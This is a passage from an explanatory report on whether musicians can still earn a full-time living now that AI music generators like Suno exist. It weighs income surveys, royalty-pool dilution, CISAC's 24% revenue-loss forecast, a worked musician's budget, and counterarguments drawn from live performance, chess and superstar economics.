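# Can musicians still earn a full-time living once AI can generate music?

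## How musicians earn a living and what AI music generators do

AI music generators turn a short written description into a finished recording, usually with vocals. The most popular, Suno, does this in seconds for a few cents. More than 100 million people have used it, according to Lazarus (2026) in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*. But most working musicians earn only a small part of their income from recordings. How badly the generators could hurt the profession depends on where musicians' income comes from now and how many of them live on each source.

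### Kinds of musician and who pays them

A full-time professional musician spends most of their working time making, performing or teaching music and earns most of their income from it. This includes very different jobs. Featured artists are the singers and bands whose names appear on recordings and posters. Songwriters write the material, and some never perform it. Session players record or tour behind a featured artist for a fee. Media composers write music to order for films, advertisements and games. Orchestral players may have a salary, which is unusual in music. Function bands play at weddings and company parties. Music teachers work in schools or take private pupils.

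Most musicians combine several kinds of work. The charity Help Musicians and the Musicians' Union surveyed 5,867 British musicians online in early 2023. Their *Musicians’ Census Financial Insight Report* (2023) found that working musicians held three or four roles on average. Among respondents, 80% performed, 44% wrote music and 36% gave private lessons.

Musicians are paid in different ways, including through collecting societies, which license music on behalf of their members and share out the fees.

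| Income stream | Who pays | Who depends on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Concerts and functions | Ticket buyers, venues, wedding couples, companies, churches | Featured artists, function bands, orchestral players |
| Teaching | Pupils, parents, schools | Teachers, and many performers |
| Recording royalties | Streaming services and record buyers, through a label or distributor | Featured artists |
| Songwriting royalties | Streaming services, broadcasters and venues, through publishers and collecting societies | Songwriters |
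| Commissions and session fees | Film, television and game producers, advertisers, labels | Media composers, session players |
| Production music (ready-made library tracks) | Video makers, advertisers, shops | Media composers |
| Sync licences (permission to use music with moving pictures) | Film, television and game producers, advertisers | Owners of songs and recordings |
| Merchandise | Fans | Featured artists with a following |

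A musician with four of these income streams can lose one and carry on, but some musicians have fewer. The Future of Music Coalition, a US advocacy group, observed in *Rethinking Music Artist Revenue Streams* that a songwriter who did not perform typically had only publishing income. A composer who writes only library tracks is in much the same position.

### What musicians earn

The German figures are the most trustworthy, because most other surveys count whoever chooses to answer. For the German Music Information Centre's *Professional music making in Germany*, the Allensbach Institute, a pollster, interviewed a representative sample of about 650 professional musicians face to face at the end of 2022. Making music brought in 62% of their income, teaching it 17%, and work unrelated to music 15%. Only 30% lived from artistic work alone, but roughly two thirds had no job outside music, and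 most of these would count as living from music if teaching is included. Average take-home pay from all sources was €2,660 a month. Employed musicians averaged €2,940 and freelancers €2,460, and one musician in five took home less than €1,500.

The British census accepted volunteers, including people who only intended to earn money from music, and its numbers look worse. Average income from music was £20,700 a year, and the median, estimated from income bands, was around £15,000. Forty per cent of respondents earned all their income from music. They averaged about £30,000, which is probably too high because the analysts left out anyone earning less than £7,000. Full-time employees in this group averaged £38,875 and the self-employed £27,600.

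American musicians have relatively high hourly pay, but many get few hours of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Musicians and Singers*, puts their median pay at $42.45 an hour in 2024, against $23.80 for all workers. This figure leaves out the self-employed, who hold 47% of the 169,800 jobs. WageDex's *Musicians and Singers Pay*, which republishes the Bureau's data, notes that there is no annual figure because the work often does not run all year. *Survey Finds U.S. Musicians Experience Lower Incomes, Higher Rates Of Sexual Harassment* (Nicholson, 2018) reports on an older survey of more than 1,200 American musicians, in which 61% said that music did not cover their living expenses. Their most common source of music income was live performance, followed by lessons and then by singing or playing at religious services. Religious organisations employ 43% of the occupation, according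 to Data USA's *Musicians and singers*.

The newest survey, *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era* (De Rijk and Prey, 2026), covers 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea, countries that researchers have mostly neglected. The musicians were recruited in 2025 through social media and local networks. Music was a full-time career for 501 of them, by their own description. Yet only about 19% of the whole sample had earned more than €10,000 from music in the previous year, so at least two in five of the self-described full-timers must have earned no more than that, though €10,000 buys more in Lagos than in Amsterdam. Musicians with recording contracts earned much more than those without. The median artist earned between €30,000 and €50,000 on a major label, between €10,000 and €30,000 on an independent label, and between €1,000 and €10,000 without a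 label. Musicians without a label made up 84% of the sample.

De Rijk and Prey also asked how much of this money came from streaming. A quarter of respondents put it at 5% of their income or less, and only 8% put it above three quarters. More than half did not know or would not say, so the shares are rough, but they fit the American ranking, in which stage work and lessons come first. The German survey is less useful here because its 62% for making music combines concert fees with royalties and commissions. Separate figures would help, since a generator can supply a recording but cannot perform live.

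### Two rights and one pool

Every recorded track contains two separate pieces of property: the song (its melody and words), which belongs to the songwriters and their publishers, and the recording, which belongs to the performer or, very often, to a label. A singer who writes her own material and releases it herself owns both. A session guitarist on the same track normally owns neither and lives mainly from the fee. An advertiser who wants to use the track needs permission for both the song and the recording, and pays for each.

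Streaming services pay for both rights from the same subscription money. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains that they combine all subscribers' payments and divide part of the total, called the royalty pool, according to how often subscribers played each track. This method is called pro-rata payment.

Suppose a service has 100 subscribers who each pay €10 a month, and it passes on €700 of the €1,000. Together the subscribers play 100,000 tracks a month. A singer whose track gets 1,000 of those plays has 1% of the total, so the track brings in €7, which the owners of the recording and of the song divide. If total plays rise to 125,000 while the number of subscribers stays the same, and her track still gets 1,000 plays, its share falls to 0.8% and it brings in €5.60. When the extra plays go to AI-generated tracks, this loss is called dilution.

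The same arithmetic means that a subscriber's money isn't divided according to what that subscriber plays. If a subscriber plays only this singer, but only 100 times in the first month, €7 of the subscriber's money goes into the pool and the singer gets 70 cents of it.

Spotify, the largest streaming service, pays no royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 plays a year. In 2025, 88% of streaming tracks fell below that threshold, according to *Revisiting the Pyramid of Inequality that is Streaming Music* in the musician's newsletter dadadrummer.

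### What the generators make and what it costs

*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) describes how people use Suno and its rival Udio, based on 101,953 songs that users made in 2024. The user types a description of the song, the system uses it to write lyrics and style tags, such as a genre or an instrument, and a music model turns the lyrics and tags into sound. Users who want more control can write the lyrics and tags themselves, or ask for an instrumental. Few users seem to spend long on the prompt, since the median length was about 80 characters, or roughly a dozen words. Casini and colleagues list Google among the large companies with systems of this type, and Google's model, Lyria, also generates music from a written description.

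The tools have since become better at revision. *Introducing v6*, by Suno's chief executive Shulman (2026), presents the company's current models, which accept audio, images and video as well as text. A user can change one word of a lyric without changing the rest of the song, or have a gospel choir sing the chorus instead.

Suno generates two songs per request, according to its *v6 FAQ*. Its cheaper paid plan costs $8 to $10 a month, and the company's June 2026 price list, *Start making music for free*, allowed subscribers up to 500 songs a month, or at most two cents a song for someone who made all 500. Releasing a song now costs more. Music Business Worldwide reported in *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* that, since 3 September 2026, subscribers on this plan can download only 20 songs a month before paying extra. Songs must be downloaded before they can be sold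 or put on a streaming service, so each of the 20 costs 40 to 50 cents. The more expensive plan, at $24 to $30 a month for 60 downloads, costs the same per song, but its subscribers can still download without limit through Suno's production software. Udio has switched off downloads altogether.

Even at 50 cents each, 85 AI-generated songs cost only as much as one hour of a salaried American musician's time at the median wage.

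Suno had 2 million paying subscribers and yearly revenue of about $300 million by July 2026, according to Lazarus. The company says it has 100 million users. Varvaris (2026), in *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users*, describes a leaked dataset with just over 55 million email addresses, though the leak may not include every account.

In September 2025, Suno users were making around 7 million tracks a day and playing 20 million minutes of music a day on the platform, according to the Indian newspaper The Statesman. That is less than three minutes of listening for each new track, or roughly one play. Much of this music probably resembles the songs that Amy Wu Martin, a Suno investor, generates for her son, which no musician would have been commissioned to make.

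The market research firm MIDiA Research, in *The future of the music creator economy*, counts 148.7 million "music creators" in 2025, up 167% in five years, but the total includes people who only type prompts into AI music generators. The number of musicians grew by 33% over the same period. Many more people are therefore competing for work, though AI may not have caused that increase.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted music

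A track is AI-generated when a model produces the music and any vocals from a prompt, with little human playing or singing. It is AI-assisted when people write or perform the music but use AI for part of the job, such as mixing, lyrics or a backing part. AI assistance is already common among professionals. Casini and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 35% of the members of GEMA and SACEM, the German and French collecting societies, had used AI in their work, as had 51% of members under 35. Constantin (2026) argues in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno's newest functions, such as isolating one instrument from a recording, are tools for people who already make music.

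AI tools that assist one kind of musician can replace another. A songwriter who uses a model to generate a gospel choir for her chorus has made AI-assisted music and kept her own income, but she hasn't hired a choir. Session players and singers are the most exposed to this substitution.

### When music would stop being a viable profession

Music is "economically unviable" if few people can live from it full-time, even though somebody will always pay some musicians. A workable test is to count the people in a country who earn at least the national median wage from music, including teaching, and see whether that number falls.

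According to Rolling Stone UK, British musicians who live wholly from music earn £30,000 on average, £4,000 below the UK median. This puts the bar for a full-time living, the median, at about £34,000. In the Musicians' Census, 18% of respondents were above that level. They answered in early 2023, before today's AI generators were in wide use, so the results roughly show incomes before AI. Most British musicians were already below the bar, so their low pay is not evidence of AI's effect, and only a change from this level would be. The organisers plan to repeat the census every three to five years, according to Help Musicians' *First ever Musicians’ Census provides unparalleled insight*, so the next results should come between 2026 and 2028.

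The median worker in the United States earned $49,500 in 2024. A musician on the median hourly wage would earn that by working about 22 paid hours a week, all year round. That rate is high enough to live on, but most American musicians don't get enough paid hours. If AI hurts their earnings, the damage may show up first as fewer bookings and sessions, while hourly pay holds steady or even rises as the worst-paid musicians leave.

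This bar is strict. Only 23% of the British respondents said they could not support themselves or their families from music, so many get by on less than the median wage. A lower bar would count more musicians as earning a living, but it would also depend on how frugally they are willing to live, which could change even if demand for their work did not.

The test also counts the number of musicians who earn a good living, not their percentage. If the number of musicians grows by a third, as MIDiA Research found, and the number of good livings stays the same, the share of musicians who pass falls by a quarter. No agreed line separates a shrinking profession from an unviable one. Losing one living in ten would make for a bad decade, of the sort musicians have been through before. If nine in ten disappeared, almost everybody who makes music would do it alongside another job, even if stadium tours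 still sold well.

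## The argument that AI music will end full-time music work

The case for expecting most full-time livings in music to disappear consists of six claims:

1. A generator makes a finished track for almost nothing.
2. Listeners cannot tell the track from one that people made.
3. Listeners, commercial buyers and streaming services therefore switch to AI music.
4. The money that used to pay for human recordings and commissions goes elsewhere.
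5. The income that remains, mostly from concerts and teaching, is too small to live on.
6. The small jobs that turn beginners into professionals disappear, so nobody replaces the musicians who retire.

### Who makes the argument

Gust Moons's essay *Mark My Words* (Hypebot, 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. Moons, who has made his living in artist management, labels and marketing, writes that if making a song no longer requires an artist, "it's the end of the artist economy". A synthesizer still needs a musician, but a tool that writes, performs and produces a track from a prompt does the artist's job. Moons doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, because he sees Suno and Udio as just companies with websites and servers, and believes the music industry can decide what role to allow them. He wants fully AI-generated tracks to earn no royalties.

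Musicians' organisations usually make a narrower claim about royalties. In April 2024, Billie Eilish, Bon Jovi and other artists signed an open letter warning that AI songs would "substantially dilute the royalty pools" (Fortune, 2024). The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, a February 2026 open letter, makes the same claim. Its signatories include the heads of the Music Artists Coalition and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*.

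Musicians survived the phonograph, the CD and streaming, but the signatories argue that those technologies copied and distributed existing music, whereas Suno competes with the people who make it. This contrast is slightly overstated, since recorded sound put many cinema musicians out of work around 1930, although somebody still had to play on the recordings. The signatories welcome what they call responsible AI and don't predict the end of the profession.

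Many songwriters fear for their living. In late 2023, 15,073 members of the collecting societies GEMA and SACEM answered an online survey for *AI and Music*, a Goldmedia study that the societies commissioned. Of these, 71% agreed that AI could leave music creators unable to make a living from their work. Far fewer (26%) agreed that AI music was increasingly replacing human music, and 38% disagreed. Only about 5% of members responded, and worried members were probably more likely to do so.

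### Which claims are facts and which are forecasts

A generated song already costs so much less than a musician's fee that further price cuts hardly matter.

Whether listeners can tell AI music from human music is also a factual question, which blind listening tests can answer. But the argument mostly doesn't depend on listeners being unable to tell. A café owner who wants pleasant background music or a television producer with a small budget can choose AI music knowingly. Whether listeners can tell matters only where people would insist on a human musician if they knew the music was AI-generated, which is why Moons wants clear labels on AI-generated tracks.

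Most of the argument depends on a forecast that people will switch to AI music. Switching is most plausible where somebody other than the listener chooses the music. *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), by the consulting firm PMP Strategy, classed 41% of Spotify's 100 most popular playlists as mood or activity playlists, which people tend to put on without choosing each track. A streaming service could fill such playlists with tracks it generated itself and keep the royalties. Commercial buyers could also generate their own music. Michael Haves, a theatre and film composer quoted by Goldmedia, expects directors and music supervisors to do so eventually.

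The huge supply of AI music is weaker evidence of switching than it looks. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that almost 40% of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI, though that figure may include music that people wrote and performed. The streaming service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Hypebot. Moons himself says no audience is asking for that much AI music. People can upload a track that costs 50 cents without expecting anyone to play it.

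Dilution takes money from human musicians if listeners switch to AI music, and it can do so even if nobody switches. The Trichordist cites Deezer's judgement that 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service are fraudulent, which usually means that software plays the tracks to collect royalties. If a service fails to catch such streams and pays for them, human musicians lose money even though their audience listens as much as before. Commissions are not paid from a shared pool, so a producer who generates a soundtrack instead of hiring a composer keeps the whole fee.

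The last two claims are also forecasts, and the conclusion needs only one of them, so anyone who rejects it has to answer both. If the remaining income is too small, working musicians have to give up full-time music, whether or not beginners can still get in. If the beginners' jobs disappear, the profession shrinks more slowly, as people retire, even if all current musicians keep a good income.

### The forecast of a 24% loss

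People who make this argument often cite a figure for the lost money, usually from a forecast that PMP Strategy produced for CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies. CISAC published the forecast in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024). According to the forecast, AI puts 24% of music creators' revenue at risk in 2028, an annual loss of €4 billion. By then, AI music would account for about 20% of streaming services' revenue and about 60% of music libraries' revenue.

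"Music creators" here means songwriters and composers, as the trade publication Complete Music Update points out, and their "revenue" is the money that collecting societies collect for them. The calculation excludes concert fees, income from lessons, session fees, performers' income from recordings, and composers' upfront commission fees.

PMP Strategy started from the societies' collections in 2023, about €10 billion, and projected that they would grow to €16 billion in 2028 if generative AI did not exist. It then estimated what share of each kind of income AI would take by 2028:

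| Source of songwriters' royalties | Share lost to AI in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Digital (streaming, social media, online video) | 30% |
| Television and radio | 22% |
| Live and background music | 22% |
| CDs and video | 21% |
| Other | Little or none |

Together these losses come to 24% of the €16 billion, or about €4 billion.

The percentages in the table are expert guesses. PMP Strategy based them on about 50 interviews with people in the music and film industries and on workshops with collecting societies. It then checked its assumptions with CISAC's team. Guessing was reasonable because there was little substitution to measure in 2024, but many of the people guessing stood to benefit from a high number. CISAC wanted governments to make AI companies pay for the music they train on, and its director general, Gadi Oron, said at the launch that the study was meant to give governments evidence.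 HBS Economics' *The Economic Impact of Generative AI on the Danish Music Industry* (2025), which reuses the percentages, notes that PMP Strategy did not disclose exactly what each category contains.

The 24% loss is relative to the €16 billion that songwriters would have received without AI. Losing €4 billion would leave them with €12 billion, a fifth more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation. PMP Strategy also expected human-made music to earn 80% of a €57 billion streaming market in 2028, or about €46 billion, compared with about €36 billion in 2023. The 24% is easy to misread as a fall from current earnings. CISAC's announcement warned that creators could lose a large share of their "current income", and Roberto Neri, who heads the Ivors Academy, a British songwriters' organisation, said that songwriters and media composers "face losing nearly a quarter of their income".

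Musicians' total income can grow while their average income falls. MIDiA Research's count of musicians grew by a third in the five years to 2025. If the number of songwriters grew as much between 2023 and 2028, a fifth more money in total would leave each of them with about a tenth less on average than in 2023, before inflation. Without AI, on the same assumptions, each would have had a fifth more than in 2023.

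Music streaming accounts for only about €0.9 billion of the €4 billion forecast loss. The rest comes mainly from social media, television, radio, games, and background music in shops and restaurants. So most of the forecast loss could still happen even if AI-generated tracks never reach 20% of streaming revenue.

The loss would also fall very unevenly. The "60% of music libraries' revenue" is 57% rounded up, and in the study's breakdown it covers music for business use generally, including social media, advertising and shops. A composer of production music therefore risks a loss much closer to 57% than to the average of 24%, while a songwriter whose fans look for her by name risks less than the average.

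### Two similar estimates

Goldmedia had reached a similar figure some months earlier, when it estimated that AI would put up to 27% of music creators' revenue in Germany and France at risk by 2028. That would be €950 million in 2028 alone and about €2.7 billion from 2023 to 2028.

The two estimates share a method and much the same kind of source, so neither independently confirms the other. Goldmedia also projected royalties without AI, by continuing the average growth of 2017 to 2022. It then used expert interviews, earlier research and the societies' own data to judge how much of each category AI would replace. The clients were again collecting societies, and both belong to CISAC. The agreement shows that people in this part of the industry had similar expectations in 2023 and 2024, but it is much weaker evidence that those expectations were right.

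HBS Economics predicted that Denmark's music industry would lose 28% of its recorded-music revenue to AI in 2030. It made the forecast for the Danish songwriters' society Koda and the Danish record labels' association, but took its loss rates from PMP Strategy, so it is not independent either. The forecast still shows how much the outcome depends on assumed growth. Without AI, HBS Economics expected Danish revenue to grow by about 2% a year after inflation, whereas PMP Strategy assumed almost 10% a year worldwide, apparently before inflation. With nearly the same loss rates, Danish revenue in 2030 ends up almost a fifth below its 2024 level, while the world's songwriters end up a fifth above where they started. Whether musicians become poorer than they are today therefore depends as much on how fast the music business grows as on AI.

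### How the forecast looks in 2026

Collections have kept growing. CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025) puts music royalties for 2024 at €12.59 billion, which the trade magazine Music Week reports as a 7.2% rise. That implies about €11.7 billion for 2023, well above the starting point PMP Strategy used, so only the growth rates can be compared, not the totals. *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that collections for all the arts rose by just over 11% in 2025, partly because of a one-off effect at the MLC, the American body that collects songwriters' streaming royalties. This growth doesn't refute the forecast, because most of the predicted loss comes after 2025.

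The record industry's growth is an even weaker test, because the royalty pool can grow while human musicians' share of it falls. Recorded music brought in $31.7 billion in 2025, 6.4% more than the year before, according to AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026*. IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) shows that streaming revenue rose by 7.7%. PMP Strategy assumed that AI would have about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025, and only figures on what people play can show whether it did.

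People took up AI music generators very quickly. PMP Strategy counted 12 million Suno users and 860,000 new tracks a day in mid-2024, and both numbers have since grown about eightfold. Spending has grown more slowly. PMP Strategy expected all AI music services, including tools for professionals, to earn about €0.6 billion in 2025, and Suno's annual revenue had reached only about $300 million by July 2026.

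PMP Strategy's legal assumption is now the most out of date. It assumed an "unchanged regulatory framework", in which AI companies train on music without paying for it, and as Music Business Worldwide's *Market for Gen AI outputs to be worth over $16bn annually* noted, it included no scenario in which they paid. This matched the facts at the time, since according to Oron no AI developer had a licence from any of CISAC's 225 member societies. By 2026, AI developers had signed 274 licences across the creative industries, including music deals signed by Suno and Udio, according to a WPI Economics study cited by Music Business Worldwide.

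These licences may not help the people in the forecast much. The Line of Best Fit reports that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, has begun legal action against Universal and Warner for settling with AI companies without compensating musicians. Songwriters' societies are further behind in licensing AI companies. In December 2026 a French oversight body was still urging SACEM and six other societies to agree on principles for their first AI licences, according to *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* (Loupia, 2026). A licence fee makes up for lost work only if it is large enough and reaches the musician who lost the work.

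### An invented musician's budget

None of these forecasts covers jobs. PMP Strategy states in its summary that the study does not focus on detailed effects on employment. To tell whether lost revenue would stop musicians from earning a living, we need to know where their income comes from and what they spend to earn it.

A hypothetical British musician sings at concerts and weddings, teaches, releases her own songs, and writes music for advertisers and libraries. She earns £48,000 a year before costs. Her studio, van, instruments, insurance and accountant cost £12,000, however much work she gets. That leaves £36,000 before tax, which is more than most British musicians make. If that figure fell below the £27,000 she could earn in an office job, full-time music would no longer be worth it financially.

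| | Without AI | 24% off everything | 24% off royalties and commissions only | 20% off royalties, 57% off commissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts and functions | £17,000 | £12,920 | £17,000 | £17,000 |
| Teaching | £10,000 | £7,600 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Royalties | £5,000 | £3,800 | £3,800 | £4,000 |
| Commissions and production music | £16,000 | £12,160 | £12,160 | £6,880 |
| Fixed costs | −£12,000 | −£12,000 | −£12,000 | −£12,000 |
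| **Net income** | **£36,000** | **£24,480** | **£30,960** | **£25,880** |

If she loses 24% of her income from every source, her net income falls by 32%, because her costs stay the same, and she would be better off in the office. If she loses 24% of only her royalties and commissions, her net income falls by 14% and she carries on with music.

The break-even loss is her spare income (her earnings minus her costs and the £27,000) divided by the income that AI threatens. She has £9,000 to spare. If AI threatened all £48,000, she could afford to lose 19% of it. If it threatens only the £21,000 from royalties and commissions, she can afford to lose 43% of that.

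An equal loss across all income is the least realistic case, because neither PMP Strategy nor Goldmedia expects AI to replace wedding singers or piano teachers. The last column uses PMP Strategy's market shares for AI in streaming and business music. It is probably too pessimistic, because some of that share can come from customers who would never have hired a composer. But it still shows how a musician with two safe sources of income could end up below her limit. A composer with the same turnover and costs who writes only production music would have £8,640 left after a 57% loss.

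She fails the stricter test, the British median wage of about £34,000, much sooner, after losing £2,000, or about a tenth of her royalties and commissions. Her living would therefore be counted as lost under that test long before she had a financial reason to quit.

The budget also leaves out what she does with the free time. If she lost all her royalties and commissions to AI and gave up a studio that cost £4,000 a year, she would have £19,000 left and would need to earn about 30% more from concerts and pupils to match the office job. One musician might manage that, but every composer who lost commissions would be looking for the same weddings and pupils, which would push fees down even for musicians whom AI had not directly affected. The argument can therefore succeed even if AI never performs live or teaches, as long as it pushes enough people into that work.

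### How beginners get in

Film composers usually start with low-paid jobs, such as library tracks, small adverts and low-budget documentaries. These jobs give them practice, credits and contacts, and after some years lead to a better commission. PMP Strategy expects AI to take over much of the music in low-budget productions, while expensive ones continue to hire famous composers. If that is right, the best jobs will survive, but new composers will lose the jobs that lead to them. Established composers might notice very little for a decade or two.

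There is little direct evidence. Around 2023, Michael Beckmann, a film composer, told Goldmedia that AI already worked really well for television documentaries that need only a "carpeting" of mood music. He said "a lot of career starters" were already losing their jobs in such work. This is one composer's impression and isn't based on a count of lost jobs.

Goldmedia also expects fewer jobs for session players as digital versions of instruments improve. In its account, AI makes it easier to get into music libraries, because anyone can now generate tracks and submit them. As the libraries fill up, each composer's share of the income falls and no longer provides a living.

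New recording artists may face something similar. Moons reports that, over the past year, respected labels have released more and more tracks under new names with no biography, social media or online history. He admits he can't prove these artists are AI. If many are, some of those releases might otherwise have gone to real newcomers.

Many musicians start in other ways, though. Function bands, church musicians and private teachers get their first paid work from people who want a musician there in person. Younger songwriters also seem less worried than older ones. In Goldmedia's survey, the younger the members were, the less likely they were to believe that AI was replacing human music, although only 3% of respondents were under 25. Collecting societies know when each member joined and how much each has been paid, so they could check whether members who joined after 2023 earn less in their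 first years than earlier members did in theirs.

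## Two opposing views: demand for human musicians lasts, or payment rules decide

Two groups dispute the displacement argument, the claim that AI music will end most full-time music careers. One group, mostly economists and consultants, expects people to keep paying human musicians. The other, mostly musicians' organisers and critics of streaming services, points out that few people could make a living from music before AI, and blames contracts and platform rules for this.

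### Why people might go on paying musicians

Hotels and bars still hire pianists, even though the player piano, which can play without one, was invented in 1895. The economist Adam Ozimek gives this example in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. Recordings were a far more serious competitor, but bars still pay bad bands to play even though people can hear the greatest performances ever recorded almost for free. Ozimek counts more than 200,000 employed musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850.

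One of Ozimek's readers replied that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times. That leaves a little over half as many musicians per head as in 1900. The count also doesn't show how many musicians earn a good living. Still, the occupation grew during a century in which recorded music became almost free and, as Ozimek concedes, cinema musicians lost their jobs to sound films.

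The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes a general mechanism that could sustain demand for human musicians. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and today less than 2% are. Machines made food cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas cites an estimate that over 75% of such shifts happen because people get richer, and the rest because relative prices change. He expects that as people get richer, they will spend a growing share of their income in what he calls the "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what the customer is paying for. His examples include teaching, hospitality and the arts.

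In music, a performer's presence, a known person behind the songs, and a scene that fans share with each other stay scarce and resist automation. Drawing on the economist William Baumol, Skidelsky (2024) notes in *The Enduring Appeal of Live Performance* that a string quartet needs as much of its players' time for a Beethoven piece as it did in 1800. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with factory goods. Imas welcomes this because the higher price pays for human work, but a pub landlord with a small budget may put on a playlist instead.

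### What has to be true for musicians to benefit

This reasoning helps musicians only if listeners care who made the music, can find out, and spend the money they save on musicians.

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Bain, about 62% of US consumers said they would be less likely to engage with music made wholly or partly by AI, or would not engage with it at all. Their spending may not match their answers, and only experiments and sales can show whether it does. Bain expects AI to offer a cheap alternative to production music and to the music people play while they sleep or study. Mulligan (2026), in *Why the music industry needs to learn to live with AI*, argues that AI won't replace human music but will "increasingly displace it", which falls between the two views.

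People can easily tell whether a musician is human at a concert or a piano lesson, but with a recording they depend on disclosure. The Velvet Sundown, a "band" on Spotify, had more than a million streams before it emerged that AI had generated its music, pictures and life story. Some musicians try to prove that they are human. Mary Spender, whom Mulligan quotes, uses her YouTube channel as "proof of work". This takes time and suits musicians who are good on camera.

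The condition about spending is the hardest to meet, because cheap AI music saves listeners hardly any money. A Spotify subscriber pays the same monthly fee whoever made the tracks. The savings go to companies that would otherwise have commissioned music, and possibly to the streaming services. Suppose an advertiser saves a £2,000 composer's fee and passes it all on to customers as lower prices. If they spend 1% of the £2,000 on live music, musicians get back £20.

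The case for lasting demand therefore depends on AI making people in general richer. The invented British musician with £16,000 of commissions would lose about £9,100 if AI took 57% of them. To make up for it, her £17,000 from concerts and functions would have to rise by 54%. Assuming that spending on live music grows by 1.5% for every 1% that incomes grow, incomes would have to rise by about a third, which would take some 15 years at 2% a year. AI may speed up income growth, but her commissions could disappear much sooner, and new musicians could compete for the extra concert money.

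Imas thinks the share of the economy that goes to workers as a whole may well shrink. He also says his reasoning works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change, so it applies less well to a musician in Nigeria.

### The comparison with chess

Chess is a popular example of a human skill that people still value after machines surpassed it. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the best players now have no chance against a good chess program. But sponsors still pay for human tournaments. The prize fund of the 2025 Grand Swiss, a major open tournament, rose to a record $855,000, according to *Heartbreak for Sara Khadem* (2025) from FIDE, the international chess federation.

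Very few players can live on prizes, though. Magnus Carlsen won $1,455,276 in 2025, but only 26 players won more than $100,000, according to Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen tops chess earnings in 2025 with nearly $1.5 million* (2026), and that was a sharp rise on earlier years. The top three took more than a third of the $8.5 million that the top 20 won. Shakhriyar Mamedyarov and Teimour Radjabov, two Azerbaijani grandmasters who have each won more than a million dollars in their careers, won only $38,639 and $6,275 in 2025, according to Idman.Biz's *Chess.com ranks top prize money earners in chess history* (2026). The ranking leaves out tournaments with prize funds of $10,000 or less, and players have to pay for travel and training out of their winnings.

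Other income lets more chess players make a living. Grandmasters below the elite can earn $5,000 to $20,000 by playing for a club, according to *Making Money in Chess* on Chess.com. Most need more than that. In The Chess Drum's *Can you make a living playing chess?* (2019), the grandmaster Maurice Ashley lists teaching, books, lectures and online commentary, and says, "You can't make a living if you only play." Nobody seems to have counted the players who live from playing alone, but judging from these figures, dozens seem to live on prizes, and perhaps a few hundred on prizes, club fees and stipends combined.

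Chess programs probably didn't cause this scarcity. In ChessBase's *Making A Living In Chess*, the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan recalls that the United States had hardly any professionals in the 1970s and 1980s. The grandmasters interviewed agree that the internet has made a chess career easier.

The comparison with chess is also too favourable to musicians in two ways. Chess spectators come to watch people compete, and tournament organisers ban help from programs, whereas most streaming services accept AI-generated tracks. And chess never had an equivalent of production music, where the customer wants a usable product and may not care who made it. Chess is good evidence that stars and teachers can still earn a living once machines outperform them, but it provides little evidence about session players or library composers.

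### Why full-time livings were rare before AI

The other group of critics starts from the low incomes that musicians already had before AI, such as those in the British Musicians' Census.

Cheap copying helps explain why the best performers earn so much more than the second-best, even though most of the audience can hardly tell the difference. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen attributed this gap to two conditions, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*. Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so several mediocre performances don't add up to one outstanding one. And one performance can serve a very large audience at little extra cost.

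A performer's income is the price multiplied by the size of the audience, and recordings remove the limit on the audience. Suppose ten towns each have one singer, who performs in a hall to 200 people a night. Nine of the singers charge £10 and take £2,000. The tenth is slightly better, charges £11 and takes £2,200. Now all ten release a recording for £1, and each of the 2,000 listeners buys one. The best recording costs no more than the others, so 1,500 people choose it. The best singer makes £1,500 and the other nine make about £56 each. Their singing hasn't changed, but the best singer now earns 27 times as much as each of the others, instead of 10% more.

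Real streaming is similarly lopsided. *The Canary in the Coal Mine*, a Duke University student paper by Bhargava, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports that 0.4% of artists in Britain receive more than 60% of streams. In *Liz Pelly and Brian Zayatz (Stoner Will and the Narks)*, the musician Zayatz tells the critic Pelly that his band of four divided $10 in streaming royalties for 2024.

Economists disagree about whether stars are better than other musicians. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes that they are. In his theory, people enjoy music more when they know a lot about it and can discuss it with others, so they gather around artists who are already well known, and luck can decide who those artists are. If he is right, large numbers of AI songs should do little harm to established stars, because listeners can't discuss those songs with friends who haven't heard them, but newcomers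 without a following would not have this protection.

Rosen's mechanism implies that payment rules are not the only reason a few musicians earn so much of the income, because cheap copying would concentrate income under almost any contract. The rules still decide how much the services and labels keep, which tracks listeners hear, and what less popular musicians earn.

### The streaming rules that critics blame

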